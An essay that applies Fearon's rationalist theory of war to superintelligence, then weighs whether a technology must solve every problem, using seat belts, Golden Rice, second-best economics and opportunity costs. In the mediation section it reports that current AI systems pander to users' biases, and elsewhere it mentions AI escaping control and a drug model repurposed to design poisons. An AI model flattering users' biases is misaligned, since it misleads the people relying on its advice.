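War destroys lives and property whoever wins, so two governments that could foresee the result would both gain by agreeing to it without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what prevents such agreements.

Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10.

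1. A can expect 60 from fighting, less the cost of 10, which leaves 50.
2. B can expect 40 less 10, which leaves 30.
3. B therefore prefers any deal that gives it more than 30, and so gives A less than 70.

Every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war. In general, if p is A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' losses from fighting as fractions of the territory's value, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width equals the two sides' combined losses, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. This assumes that the territory can be divided and that neither government likes gambling for its own sake.

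Rational states go to war only if something keeps them from a deal that both would prefer. A bitter quarrel or the lack of a world government is not enough to explain such a war. Fearon considered three obstacles to a deal: secrets that each side has reason to lie about, promises that nobody can enforce, and stakes that cannot be divided.

### Secrets and bluffs

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If they are dividing 100 units of territory and war would cost each the equivalent of 10 units, a side that puts its own chance of victory at 80 percent will want at least 70 units. If the other side puts its own chance at 60 percent, it will want at least 50. Together they want 120 units, so no deal can satisfy both. At these costs, this happens whenever their estimates add up to more than 120 percent.

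Governments may also misjudge how much the other side is willing to suffer. Suppose A doesn't know whether a war would cost B 10 or 30. B would concede up to 70 in the first case and up to 90 in the second. A can safely ask for 70, or ask for 90 and risk a war that is worth only 50 to it. Asking for 90 gives A more on average if A thinks the higher cost is more likely than not, so a perfectly rational government might accept an almost even chance of war. B can't convince A that war would cost it only 10 by saying so, because it would say that in either case.

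A superintelligence could estimate an enemy's strength and resolve from satellite images, budgets and troop movements better than any intelligence service. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of short papers from Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that most crises escalate because rivals misread each other. She proposes that governments and companies build AI simulations with shared standards, so that each rival can see how the other would probably interpret a blockade or a sanction.

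In another paper in the same collection, Fearon doubts that leaders could trust such forecasts. Each war happens only once, so nobody can test a forecasting system on a thousand similar cases, and it would be hard to tell a better forecast from a misleading one. If a general chooses between two routes by tossing a coin, no forecaster can reliably predict the choice before the order goes out. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further and compares explaining why one war broke out to explaining why a coin landed heads.

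But forecasts can prevent a war without being right about the winner. In the example, they only have to bring the two sides' estimates down to a total of 120 percent or less. Better advice could do this where leaders have misread public facts or believed their own propaganda. It would help less with secrets, because A's adviser would not know what B was hiding. The leader would also have to listen. Many leaders who start wars already have plenty of advisers who pander to their biases, and Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, notes that current AI systems readily pander to people's biases too.

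AI would also give states something new to keep secret. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that inspectors can count planes and missiles but not AI capability. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers, so both could expect to win. Fearon sees a possible benefit in this uncertainty, because generals who suspect their own systems are compromised may be less willing to attack.

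Even accurate information can do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some strategic situations a defender does worse with a well-informed AI helper than with none. For example, an attacker who can't tell strong countries from weak ones might settle for a border raid. If AI lets strong countries prove their strength, they will do so to avoid the raid, and the attacker will then know that the rest are weak and invade them. If half of the countries are weak, and a raid does 1 unit of damage and an invasion does 10, the average loss per country rises from 1 unit to 5. The paper notes that the harm would disappear if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing.

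### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two governments can know all the facts and still fight if the deal they both want would not last. Suppose governments A and B dispute a territory that yields 100 a year, and a war would settle its ownership for good but cost each side the equivalent of 10 a year. A has a 60 percent chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 50 a year to it on average, but B is about to acquire a weapon that will cut that chance to 20 percent. B would willingly promise A 60 a year forever to avoid being attacked first. Once B has the weapon, though, it can cut A's share to 10, and A would do no better by fighting. Even if B handed over the full 100 in the first year, A would average only 19 a year over ten years, so it does better by attacking now. Fearon concluded that preventive wars come from this inability to make binding promises, and that a shift in power alone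 would not cause them.

Better monitoring could help if the deal is an arms-control treaty. Brundage suggests building verification on the specialised chips that advanced AI needs in huge numbers and that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could account for how each large cluster of chips is used, so governments would need to worry only about unexplained computing power. He admits that signs visible from outside probably won't show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. A superintelligence might well find a way to check this without exposing a country's other secrets. But monitoring only lets A learn that B has broken its word, which prevents war if A finds out early enough to act.

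Enforcing a treaty is harder, because a machine that could punish a government for breaking it would need power over that government's forces or money. The same problem arises in the 57 conflicts that are not between states, because rebels who hand in their weapons have to trust the government afterwards. AI could cheaply watch a ceasefire line day and night, but some country would still have to send troops if the government broke the ceasefire.

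Advanced AI might itself cause a war. Brundage warns that a state could attack a rival to stop it from developing an AI that might disable the attacker's nuclear forces, and that the attacker might believe it had only weeks or months to act. He also describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so fast that the fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a preventive attack is unlikely because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack on data centres might not work, and both leading AI powers, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would grow if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would also be more dangerous during an AI race.

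Fearon thinks the fear behind such an attack is mistaken. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by vastly richer countries. To remove that kind of protection, an AI would have to help destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at nearly the same moment, in an operation nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since an enemy could smuggle bombs in. This is a persuasive account of what a careful general would conclude. But governments start preventive wars out of fear, and Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis.

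### Stakes that cannot be divided

Some disputes seem to allow only one winner, such as a quarrel over which prince should sit on a throne. Fearon found this the weakest of his three explanations for war, because governments can usually add money or other issues to the deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Sides can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts without fighting.

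If A and B held a lottery that gave A a 60 percent chance of the whole territory, each would have the same chance of winning as in a war and would save the cost of 10. A superintelligence could devise more elaborate deals. But a loser who accepts the lottery's result gets nothing, while going to war is still worth 30 to B or 50 to A. The lottery works only if something makes the loser accept the result, so the problem is again enforcement.

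In practice, a thing is often indivisible because people have decided it is. Fearon thought nationalism had made it much harder for leaders to trade land than it was for eighteenth-century princes. An adviser might quickly find a fair way to partition a holy city, but a leader who accepted it might soon be out of office.

### Leaders who gain, and victims with nothing to offer

The bargaining account treats each state as one person who suffers the harm of war. Fearon set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thought such leaders very important in practice. Suppose A's ruler expects to gain the equivalent of 15 from fighting, because a war would justify arresting the opposition. The ruler will then refuse anything less than 75, while B will concede no more than 70, so no deal is possible. Good advice would make this worse if it helped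 the ruler fight with less money and fewer lives. Anything that makes the ruler answer to the people who would die in the war might help, but there is no reason to expect an obedient AI to provide that.

Bargaining also requires each side to have something the other wants and could lose by fighting. The civilians in El Fasher had no army, and a force that wants people dead or gone gains nothing from a compromise that lets them stay. Deliberate attacks on civilians accounted for 31 percent of the deaths in 2025. An AI could warn of a coming massacre and help people escape or outsiders intervene, but it could not find terms that both sides would prefer to fighting.

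### An AI that mediated between British citizens

Mediation is the one part of this on which researchers have run large experiments. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They tested it on questions of British policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom taking part across the experiments. It worked like this:

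1. About five participants each wrote a short opinion in private.
2. One language model drafted many statements for the group. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picked winners by a simulated election.
3. Participants ranked the winning statements and wrote criticisms of the one they ranked highest as a group.
4. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and participants ranked those.

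The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

The machine also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of people on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by about eight points, equivalent to a group moving from 60–40 to 64–36. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions, so exposure to other views alone does not explain the change. Human mediators seemed to have a similar effect in the rounds they won, which suggests that the benefit comes from mediation in general and that AI's advantage is mostly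 speed and cost.

In a further test, 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed nine issues over three weeks. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that opinions moved in a common direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of prisoners, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent. Opinions on Brexit, which were more entrenched, did not move.

Later work has mostly tried to do this with more people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) proposes splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process between tables. It warns that statements written to please very large groups may be bland, and that nobody could easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions was faithful. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the limit, since participants still have to read,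 write and come back. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that some groups are much less willing to accept an AI mediator.

These are good experiments on civic discussion, but we can learn little about war from them because they leave out almost everything that makes peace hard. Participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement about the voting age, and nobody was bound by it. They had no army to conceal and little reason to lie, and the researchers say the method needs people who contribute in good faith. Suppose A would accept 50 and B would concede 70, but A tells the mediator that it needs 65 and B says it can go no higher than 55. A mediator who believes them will report that no deal exists. A cleverer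 mediator might detect both lies, but Fearon cites a theorem in economics that no general procedure can make honesty the best policy in every collective choice. The lack of movement on Brexit is also discouraging, since Brexit divided people far less than a war does.

### A democratic lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace, and concluded that democracies would have to ensure a good outcome themselves. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply of chips, building quickly, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, and would offer a share in AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its worst rivals did better by joining than by competing.

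The bargaining account lends this some support. Once everybody agrees that A would win 95 percent of the time, the two sides have little left to disagree about, and B will probably give way. Sharing the benefits would also make peace worth more to B. Reaching that point is difficult, because a rival that sees the lead coming is in the same position as state A in the earlier example. Its chances of winning are about to fall, and nobody can enforce a promise to treat it generously.

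Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could make such a promise believable. They find it difficult for two reasons. A country with overwhelming power would gain so much by breaking its word that the usual deterrents, such as damage to its reputation, might not stop it. Its intentions could also change, since the leaders who made the promise may not be in office when the country gains that power. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival may already doubt that AI can give anyone such power, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Fairly modest reassurance might then be enough to keep the rival from attacking.

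Rendall and colleagues object to seeking the lead at all. They argue that it would encourage a race in which each side takes less care over safety. This would add the risk of losing control of the AI to the risk of war. They see little sign so far that China is racing to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They mainly criticize a similar plan by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the United States would use its lead to gain time for safety work and then set the rules. They object that the plan assumes China would let this happen, and that a monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

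If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a lead in AI would not force Russia or China to accept the coalition's terms on anything they cared about deeply, so Amodei's plan would depend on its offer of benefits. That offer would also be the safer half of the plan, because sharing medicines and cheap energy gives nobody a reason to strike first. The case for military superiority is stronger against a rival that would use its own lead for conquest, and Amodei's critics have to explain what they would do about such a rival. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with joint research on AI safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people cannot leave all the problems AI creates for later AI to solve. An AI race is a clear example, because the temptation to attack comes before anyone has a superintelligence that might find a way out.

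### Peace imposed by a dominant power

Suppose the plan worked, or a less friendly state succeeded first, and one power became so strong that nobody dared to fight it. If deaths in organised violence then fell below an agreed threshold and stayed there, war would be solved as measured by the Uppsala counts. That might save hundreds of thousands of lives, and it would be wrong to dismiss that benefit because of how it came about.

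The terms could be very bad for the weaker side, though. If A is certain to win and fighting would leave B 10 worse off than surrendering, B will accept any share of the territory, even nothing. The territory then changes hands without any battle deaths. The Uppsala figures would still include a massacre, but not people whom the dominant power imprisoned, expelled or silenced. The weaker side would still have its grievance after losing the means to fight, so war could return as soon as the stronger side's lead shrank.

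Most people already live under a peace imposed by a dominant power, because a working government does not let its citizens settle disputes with private armies. In a decent state, they accept this partly because they can sue the government, vote it out and criticize it in public. An AI-backed peace between countries would need similar checks before it could count as solving conflict as well as stopping war. Courts would have to be able to rule against the strongest state, and the other states would need a way to make it comply. It is hard to see what would make that state comply once it could defeat all the others together, unless it had bound itself before it became so strong.

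## Must a technology solve everything to be worthwhile?

A superintelligence would probably leave some of the world's major problems unsolved. It could not make every government keep its promises or bring back a species that nobody had collected. People sometimes conclude from such gaps that it would not be worth building. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A technology is worthwhile only if it solves the major world problems.
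2. Superintelligence would leave some of those problems unsolved.
3. Therefore superintelligence is not worthwhile.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is probably true. The argument therefore depends on the first premise, the all-or-nothing standard.

A technology can be worthwhile even if it only partly solves one problem. American road-safety officials estimate that a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat passenger's risk of dying in a car crash by about 45 percent. In its main trial, the malaria vaccine RTS,S prevented only about 36 percent of cases over four years among young children who received all four doses. Several African governments still give it to children, because malaria kills hundreds of thousands of them every year and preventing a third of the cases is much better than preventing none.

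The standard also gives strange results when several technologies are considered together. Suppose five inventions each ended a different problem: poverty, hunger, climate change, ecosystem loss and war. Each invention would fail the standard on its own, although together they would solve all five problems.

A defender of the standard can reply that seat belts are a different case from superintelligence. Seat belt makers never claimed their product would end poverty, and seat belts are cheap and safe enough that a modest benefit justifies them, whereas superintelligence comes with enormous promises and risks. This reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that every technology must solve everything. The defender is now claiming that people should keep their promises and that dangerous projects need large benefits, which is much easier to defend.

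### Three mistakes that are easy to confuse

Critics of the all-or-nothing standard often call it a "nirvana fallacy". The name comes from the economist Harold Demsetz, whose *Information and Efficiency* (1969) responded to Kenneth Arrow's argument that free markets invest too little in research, so governments or other non-profit bodies should finance it. Demsetz objected to comparing a real market with an ideal one, and wanted economists to choose between "alternative real institutional arrangements" instead. A market's flaws don't show that a government would do better, because real governments have flaws too.

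Two related mistakes do not involve an imaginary alternative. All three can appear as bad arguments against seat belts:

- **Nirvana fallacy:** "Seat belts are a poor idea, because in a properly designed world cars would never crash." The speaker rejects a real option by comparing it with one that nobody can have.
- **Perfect-solution fallacy:** "Seat belts are useless, because people who wear them still die." The speaker rejects an option because part of the same problem would remain.
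- **Appeal to worse problems:** "Why bother with seat belts when millions of people are starving?" The speaker dismisses a benefit because a different problem is more serious.

The all-or-nothing standard combines the last two, since a technology fails it by leaving part of a problem unsolved or another problem untouched. It is also a nirvana fallacy if the person using it compares the technology with an imaginary alternative that would solve everything.

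An appeal to worse problems can be sound when two projects compete for the same money, because funding one has an opportunity cost. A health minister who can afford either new scanners or malaria nets should ask which would save more lives. But in the seat-belt version, there is no reason to think that fitting belts takes food from anyone.

Optimists about AI can commit the nirvana fallacy too. Demsetz linked it to three other fallacies, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023): that the grass is always greener elsewhere, that there is a free lunch, and that people could be different. Someone who compares a corrupt ministry with a flawless AI planner may commit all three. The AI might be worse than the ministry in ways nobody has seen yet, running and supervising it would cost money, and officials who ignored good advice from economists might ignore it from a machine.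 Demsetz may have made a similar mistake himself. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, says that Demsetz's famous paper on property rights, published two years before he condemned the nirvana approach, "exemplifies perfectly" that approach, because it claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one.

### Comparing options without knowing the ideal

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen, the economist behind the entitlement approach to famine, rejected an argument that a supporter of the all-or-nothing standard might make, that we need a picture of the ideal world to know whether a technology takes us closer to it. He was criticising philosophers such as John Rawls, who began by asking what a perfectly just society would look like.

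Sen argued that knowing the ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two real options. People can work out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Denali without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Knowing the ideal may not be enough either, because the option that resembles it more closely isn't always better. Someone whose favourite drink is red wine might prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red.

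In the same way, a world with 400 million extremely poor people is better than one with 811 million if nothing else differs, and nobody needs a theory of the perfect society to see this. Many comparisons are harder, because one option is better for the poor and the other for forests. Sen accepted that people might not agree on how to rank some pairs of options, but thought they could still agree on many others.

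The philosopher A. John Simmons (2010) replied that the ideal does matter if people intend to reach it. A climber who wants to reach the highest peak should not necessarily go up the nearest hill, because the route to the peak may lead through a valley. This is a fair point about long-term plans. A government might reject a small improvement today if it would block a much larger one later. But the possibility of a larger improvement justifies rejecting a smaller one only if there is some reason to think that the larger one is achievable and that the smaller one would get in its way.

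### Holding promoters to what they promised

If superintelligence only reduces poverty, hunger and climate change, critics can fairly say it has not done what Kurzweil and Altman promised. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes both men and objects that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman abilities would produce such results.

The objection matters most when people accept a harm because of the promise. The same chapter cites a 2024 news report in which Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued for going all in on data centres because "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway." The argument that extra emissions are acceptable now because AI will later fix the climate holds only if AI does fix it, or at least prevents more warming than those emissions cause. A cure for malaria, however welcome, would not make that argument sound.

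Still, a broken promise reflects on the person who made it, and the technology may be worthwhile anyway. Suppose a drug company tells investors that its new drug will cure a cancer, but it only halves the death rate. The investors may have good grounds to sue, and doctors should be more sceptical of the company's next announcement, but patients with the cancer should still take the drug. Amodei, who was more careful than Kurzweil, also shouldn't be held to Kurzweil's promise.

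### Large risks need large benefits

A seat belt needs only a small benefit to be worth having, because it costs little and rarely hurts anyone. If building superintelligence could kill everyone, getting a slightly better seat belt from it would not justify building it. The benefits have to be bigger when the possible harm is bigger, though it is hard to say how much risk a given benefit can justify.

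This principle doesn't require a technology to solve a minimum number of problems. A technology that ended malaria but did nothing about war might bring more than enough benefit to justify a small risk, while a little progress on all five major problems might not be enough to justify a large risk. Anyone applying the principle has to estimate the total benefit and how likely it is.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* rests mainly on this principle. It concludes that we have too little reason to expect a superintelligence "capable of resolving major human problems" soon enough to justify substantial risks. The chapter is more favorable to less ambitious AI. It says that a system about as capable as a person could do dangerous jobs and drudgery, and that there seem to be good reasons to try to build one and to accept some of the risks. Doing this work would not end war or climate change, so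 the chapter does not require a technology to solve everything, though its conclusion about superintelligence can sound that way.

The chapter overstates its case when it says that climate change is such a serious threat that trying to build superintelligence could itself cause human extinction. The data-centre emissions that the International Energy Agency forecasts for 2035 are less than 1 percent of what people emit now. Those emissions do harm, but they are far too small to make climate change an extinction risk. The chapter also raises the risk that a superintelligence might choose harmful goals, which is a much stronger reason to demand large benefits.

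Other critics have narrower complaints. Friedman questions value for money, while Korinek and Stiglitz worry about harm as well as insufficient help. None of their arguments depends on the premise that a technology must solve everything, so an optimist who refutes only that premise has not answered them.

### Problems that need several repairs at once

Solving one problem sometimes achieves little because others remain. Suppose a farming programme works only if the seed survives, the road stays open, the farmer gets a loan and a buyer turns up. If each has an independent 50 percent chance, the programme succeeds about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). A seed that always survives raises that to 12.5 percent, so the programme would still usually fail.

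But if someone also fixes the road, the loan and the market, the chance of success rises to 25 percent, then 50, then 100. The first repair adds only 6 percentage points and the last adds 50, although each doubles the chance of success and the programme needs all four. Judging the seed by its immediate effect would badly underrate it if the other repairs were going to follow, but the low estimate would be right if they were never going to happen.

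This gives aid agencies a good reason to plan several improvements together and, before paying for a new technology, to ask what else must go right. It could even favour a superintelligence, which might improve the seed, the loan decisions and the search for buyers at the same time, though it could do much less about a militia that had closed the road.

The argument doesn't show that all the world's problems must be solved together, though. Indonesia almost ended extreme poverty, measured by the low poverty line, while wars continued elsewhere, and vaccines protect children even where much of the health system works badly. Critics have to show which parts depend on each other in each case.

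### Partial fixes that make things worse

A partial fix can also do harm by making a problem easier to live with. Cigarette companies sold "light" cigarettes to smokers worried about their health, many of whom switched instead of quitting. These cigarettes turned out to be about as dangerous as ordinary ones, partly because smokers inhaled more deeply. Schmidt's remark about climate goals suggests that even the hope of a future fix can weaken the effort to solve a problem now.

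Economists have a more general reason to be wary of partial fixes. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting the others is no longer generally desirable. Removing one fault while another remains can leave people worse off.

Suppose one company sells all the paint in a region. A tin costs 20 to make and does 50 worth of damage to a river, for which the company pays nothing. The keenest buyer would pay 100 for a tin, and each further buyer would pay 1 less. If the company sells Q tins, they are worth 100Q − Q²/2 to the buyers and cost society 70Q, so the net benefit is

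30Q − Q²/2

The economy has two faults, a monopoly that charges too much and pollution that nobody pays for. A government could bring in competitors, which would push the price down to the cost of production, or it could tax each tin 50, the value of the damage it does.

| Reform | Tins sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 400 |
| Competition only | 80 | −800 |
| Pollution tax only | 15 | 337.5 |
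| Both | 30 | 450 |

Either reform alone makes the region worse off, but both together make it better off. The monopoly's high price was limiting the pollution, so ending the monopoly alone lets the pollution double. The tax alone makes paint so expensive that people go without it even when their gain would outweigh the damage to the river.

AI could easily produce cases like this. A system that helped fishing boats find every shoal would make fishing more efficient. With firm catch limits, crews would catch the same amount of fish using less fuel, but without limits they might destroy the stock.

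The theory shows that we can't assume an improvement in one part of a system will improve the whole, but it doesn't show that partial improvements usually do harm. In the paint example, if each tin did only 5 worth of damage instead of 50, competition alone would make the region much better off. The theory also applies to the remedies that critics of AI prefer, since the pollution tax alone made things worse too. And it is about whether fixing one cause will improve the whole, so it gives no reason to doubt benefits that people have already measured. If a vaccine has cut deaths from a disease and caused no offsetting harm elsewhere, the reduction is a real gain, even if the health system has many other faults.

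### Golden Rice

Most of these arguments come up in the long dispute over Golden Rice. White rice contains almost no vitamin A, and children who eat little else can go blind or die from infections that better-fed children survive. In the 1990s the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer set out to engineer a rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The present version uses genes from maize and a soil bacterium. The inventors gave the technology away for humanitarian use, so that poor farmers could save the seed and pay no more for it than for ordinary rice.

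Zagado, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines*, report that 15.5 percent of Filipino children under five, about two million, have too little vitamin A. They say the rate has not improved significantly in a decade, despite vitamin capsules, fortified food and nutrition lessons. A cup of cooked Golden Rice provides 30 to 50 percent of a young child's estimated average requirement.

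Opponents objected that children lack vitamin A because their families are too poor to buy vegetables, fruit and eggs, and that golden rice leaves them just as poor. The Indian activist Vandana Shiva accused its supporters of obscuring the shortage of varied, nutritious food. GMWatch's *All commercial propagation of golden rice and Bt eggplant must be stopped* quotes a press release from MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers and scientists, which called the crop "unwanted, unnecessary" and favoured farmer-led ecological agriculture.

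Supporters reply that nobody designed the rice to end poverty, or even to end vitamin A deficiency by itself. The Philippine Court of Appeals, which later ruled against the crop, recorded that its purpose was "to complement existing efforts" by supplying part of the vitamin A requirement. That may be enough for a child who gets 60 percent of the requirement from other food, because a cup of Golden Rice a day would bring the total to 90 to 110 percent. A child who gets only 20 percent from other food would reach 50 to 70 percent, which is better but still too little.

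Few people oppose capsules for leaving poverty in place, so that is not a good reason to oppose the rice. If opponents mean that the rice would weaken efforts to improve diets, they need evidence that governments would do less once they had it. The Philippines already gives out capsules while teaching families about varied diets, so one measure doesn't have to displace another.

A stronger objection is that other methods might work better. In 2008 Francesco Branca, a nutrition expert at the World Health Organization, judged that supplements, fortified food and teaching people to grow carrots or leafy vegetables were more promising for the time being. He was comparing Golden Rice with real alternatives, as Demsetz recommended. The stalled deficiency rate weakens Branca's case, but it doesn't prove that the rice would succeed where the other measures have not.

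The evidence for the rice is still thin. Its developers ran the pilot, which reached 1,305 households out of a target of a million. In a survey of 694 households, 97 percent said they would add the rice to their diet, but most had received only five kilos. The pilot did not measure whether anyone's vitamin A levels rose. Trials have shown that healthy adults convert the beta-carotene well, but researchers have not shown the same for severely undernourished children. The rice would also need shops and distributors. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey of 333 Filipino adults in which reliable information and confidence that the rice would be available most strongly influenced whether people intended to eat it. ISAAA promotes crop biotechnology.

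In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to permit commercial growing of the rice. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, and in August it confirmed the ban until government agencies submit proof of safety and meet the legal requirements. Its reasons concerned safety and oversight rather than poverty. *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts* (Kershen, 2025) reports that the court applied the precautionary principle and found that regulators had no proper system for monitoring the crops. Regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already judged the rice as safe to eat as ordinary rice, but the court was also concerned about the environment. The Philippines' national science academy protested that the ruling "unnecessarily delays" overdue innovations (NAST PHL, *766 more national scientists academicians and top scientists signed*, 2024).

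The Philippine Rice Research Institute, which develops the crop, has appealed to the Supreme Court. Kershen, a law professor who favours agricultural biotechnology, thought the ban was "apparently stayed" during the appeal. But Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), citing the US Department of Agriculture, reported in December 2025 that it was still in force. The department's account seems more reliable, because Zagado and colleagues were still waiting for legal clearance when they published in May 2026. No Supreme Court ruling had appeared by early December 2026. However, ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that in April regulators approved another genetically engineered crop, a rice with extra iron and zinc, for commercial growing.

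### When a real benefit is not enough

Defenders of a technology can make the opposite mistake of concluding that it is worthwhile because it helps with part of a problem. The harm it causes may be greater than that benefit.

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. This let manufacturers build more powerful and efficient engines, which benefited drivers for decades. But the exhaust also spread lead wherever people drove, damaging children's brains and adults' hearts. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. The additive didn't need to solve every problem with engines to be useful, but that didn't answer the doctors who were already warning about lead poisoning in the 1920s.

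The benefits that superintelligence could bring to medicine, crops and clean energy may each deserve to count, and together they may be enormous. But a list of benefits leaves out the risk of a war over AI, the workers who lose their incomes and the chance that people lose control of the system.

Promoters can also misuse the charge of perfectionism. Someone who asks a company to test its system for another year, or to build a narrower one that only designs drugs, is asking for an imperfect option that may well be feasible. Demsetz objected to alternatives that don't exist, so his argument doesn't support a company that treats its own plan and doing nothing as the only two options.

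## Compared with what? Alternatives, delay and opportunity cost

Whether a technology looks worthwhile depends on what one compares it with. Economists call the comparison the baseline, meaning what would happen without the technology. People who argue about building superintelligence now may be comparing it with any of these:

- never building it
- building it later, after more work on safety
- building narrower AI tools, such as systems that only design drugs or forecast the weather
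- spending the same money directly on poverty, disease or climate change

Suppose a superintelligence would save 10 million lives over the next twenty years by inventing medicines, while accidents and misuse would kill 4 million people on average. Waiting five years would reduce the lives saved to 7.5 million but let its makers cut the expected deaths to 1 million. A tool that only designs drugs would save 7 million lives, but its misuse would kill 200,000 people. Spending the same money on clinics, vaccines and bed nets would save 5 million lives.

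| Option | Lives saved (millions) | Lives lost (millions) | Net (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence now | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Superintelligence in five years | 7.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Drug-design tool | 7 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Clinics, vaccines and bed nets | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Building the superintelligence now would save a net 6 million lives compared with never building it, but 800,000 fewer than building the drug-design tool. The tool would save 7 million of the 10 million lives that supporters count in the superintelligence's favour, and saving the other 3 million comes with 3.8 million more deaths. If the tool saved only 6 million lives, the superintelligence would be the better choice, so the two sides need to argue about how much of the benefit a narrower tool could supply.

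Never building superintelligence may not be a realistic option. AI companies sometimes argue that if they don't build it, a less careful rival will. If that is true, the rival's system would have caused most of the same harm and found most of the same cures, so a company is responsible only for the difference between its system and the rival's.

The case for waiting depends on what people do with the time. If five years of safety work cut the expected deaths only to 2 million, waiting would lead to 5.5 million more deaths overall, and building now would be better. Bostrom has modelled this trade-off in detail. Delay could also make the eventual change more abrupt. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. They list several ways to slow it, including compulsory tests before release, but they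 also suggest that starting earlier could spread it over a longer period. Developers would then have fewer easy software improvements left to make when AI took over the research, and would run short of computing power sooner. This is speculative, but a later start does not guarantee a slower or safer transition.

### How much narrower tools could do

In medicine, materials and forecasting, narrower tools are a strong alternative to superintelligence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. It has done so for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. India's monsoon forecasts also came from systems that only forecast the weather.

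Donovan (2025) argues in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* that investors neglect specialised tools in favour of "fancy predictive text models that are bad at math." The remark about maths is out of date, since OpenAI's models have proved the local smoothing conjecture. Specialised tools may still get too little money, but the proof weakens the idea that general systems distract from serious science.

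Narrower tools do less for problems that cross several fields, such as hunger, because someone has to reconcile the results of several tools. A narrow tool can also be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a model built to search for safe drugs and set it to search for poisons instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. A drug-design tool would still be much less likely than a superintelligence to escape human control, but its makers would have to guard against misuse.

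### What else the money could buy

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which owns the AI company xAI) could together spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The total includes warehouses and rockets as well as data centres, so it overstates their spending on AI, and only some of that spending is aimed at superintelligence.

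*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the world would have to invest in cutting emissions to limit warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century. *'The world is not ready'* (Global Issues, 2026) summarises a United Nations report that estimates what developing countries need to adapt to a warmer climate.

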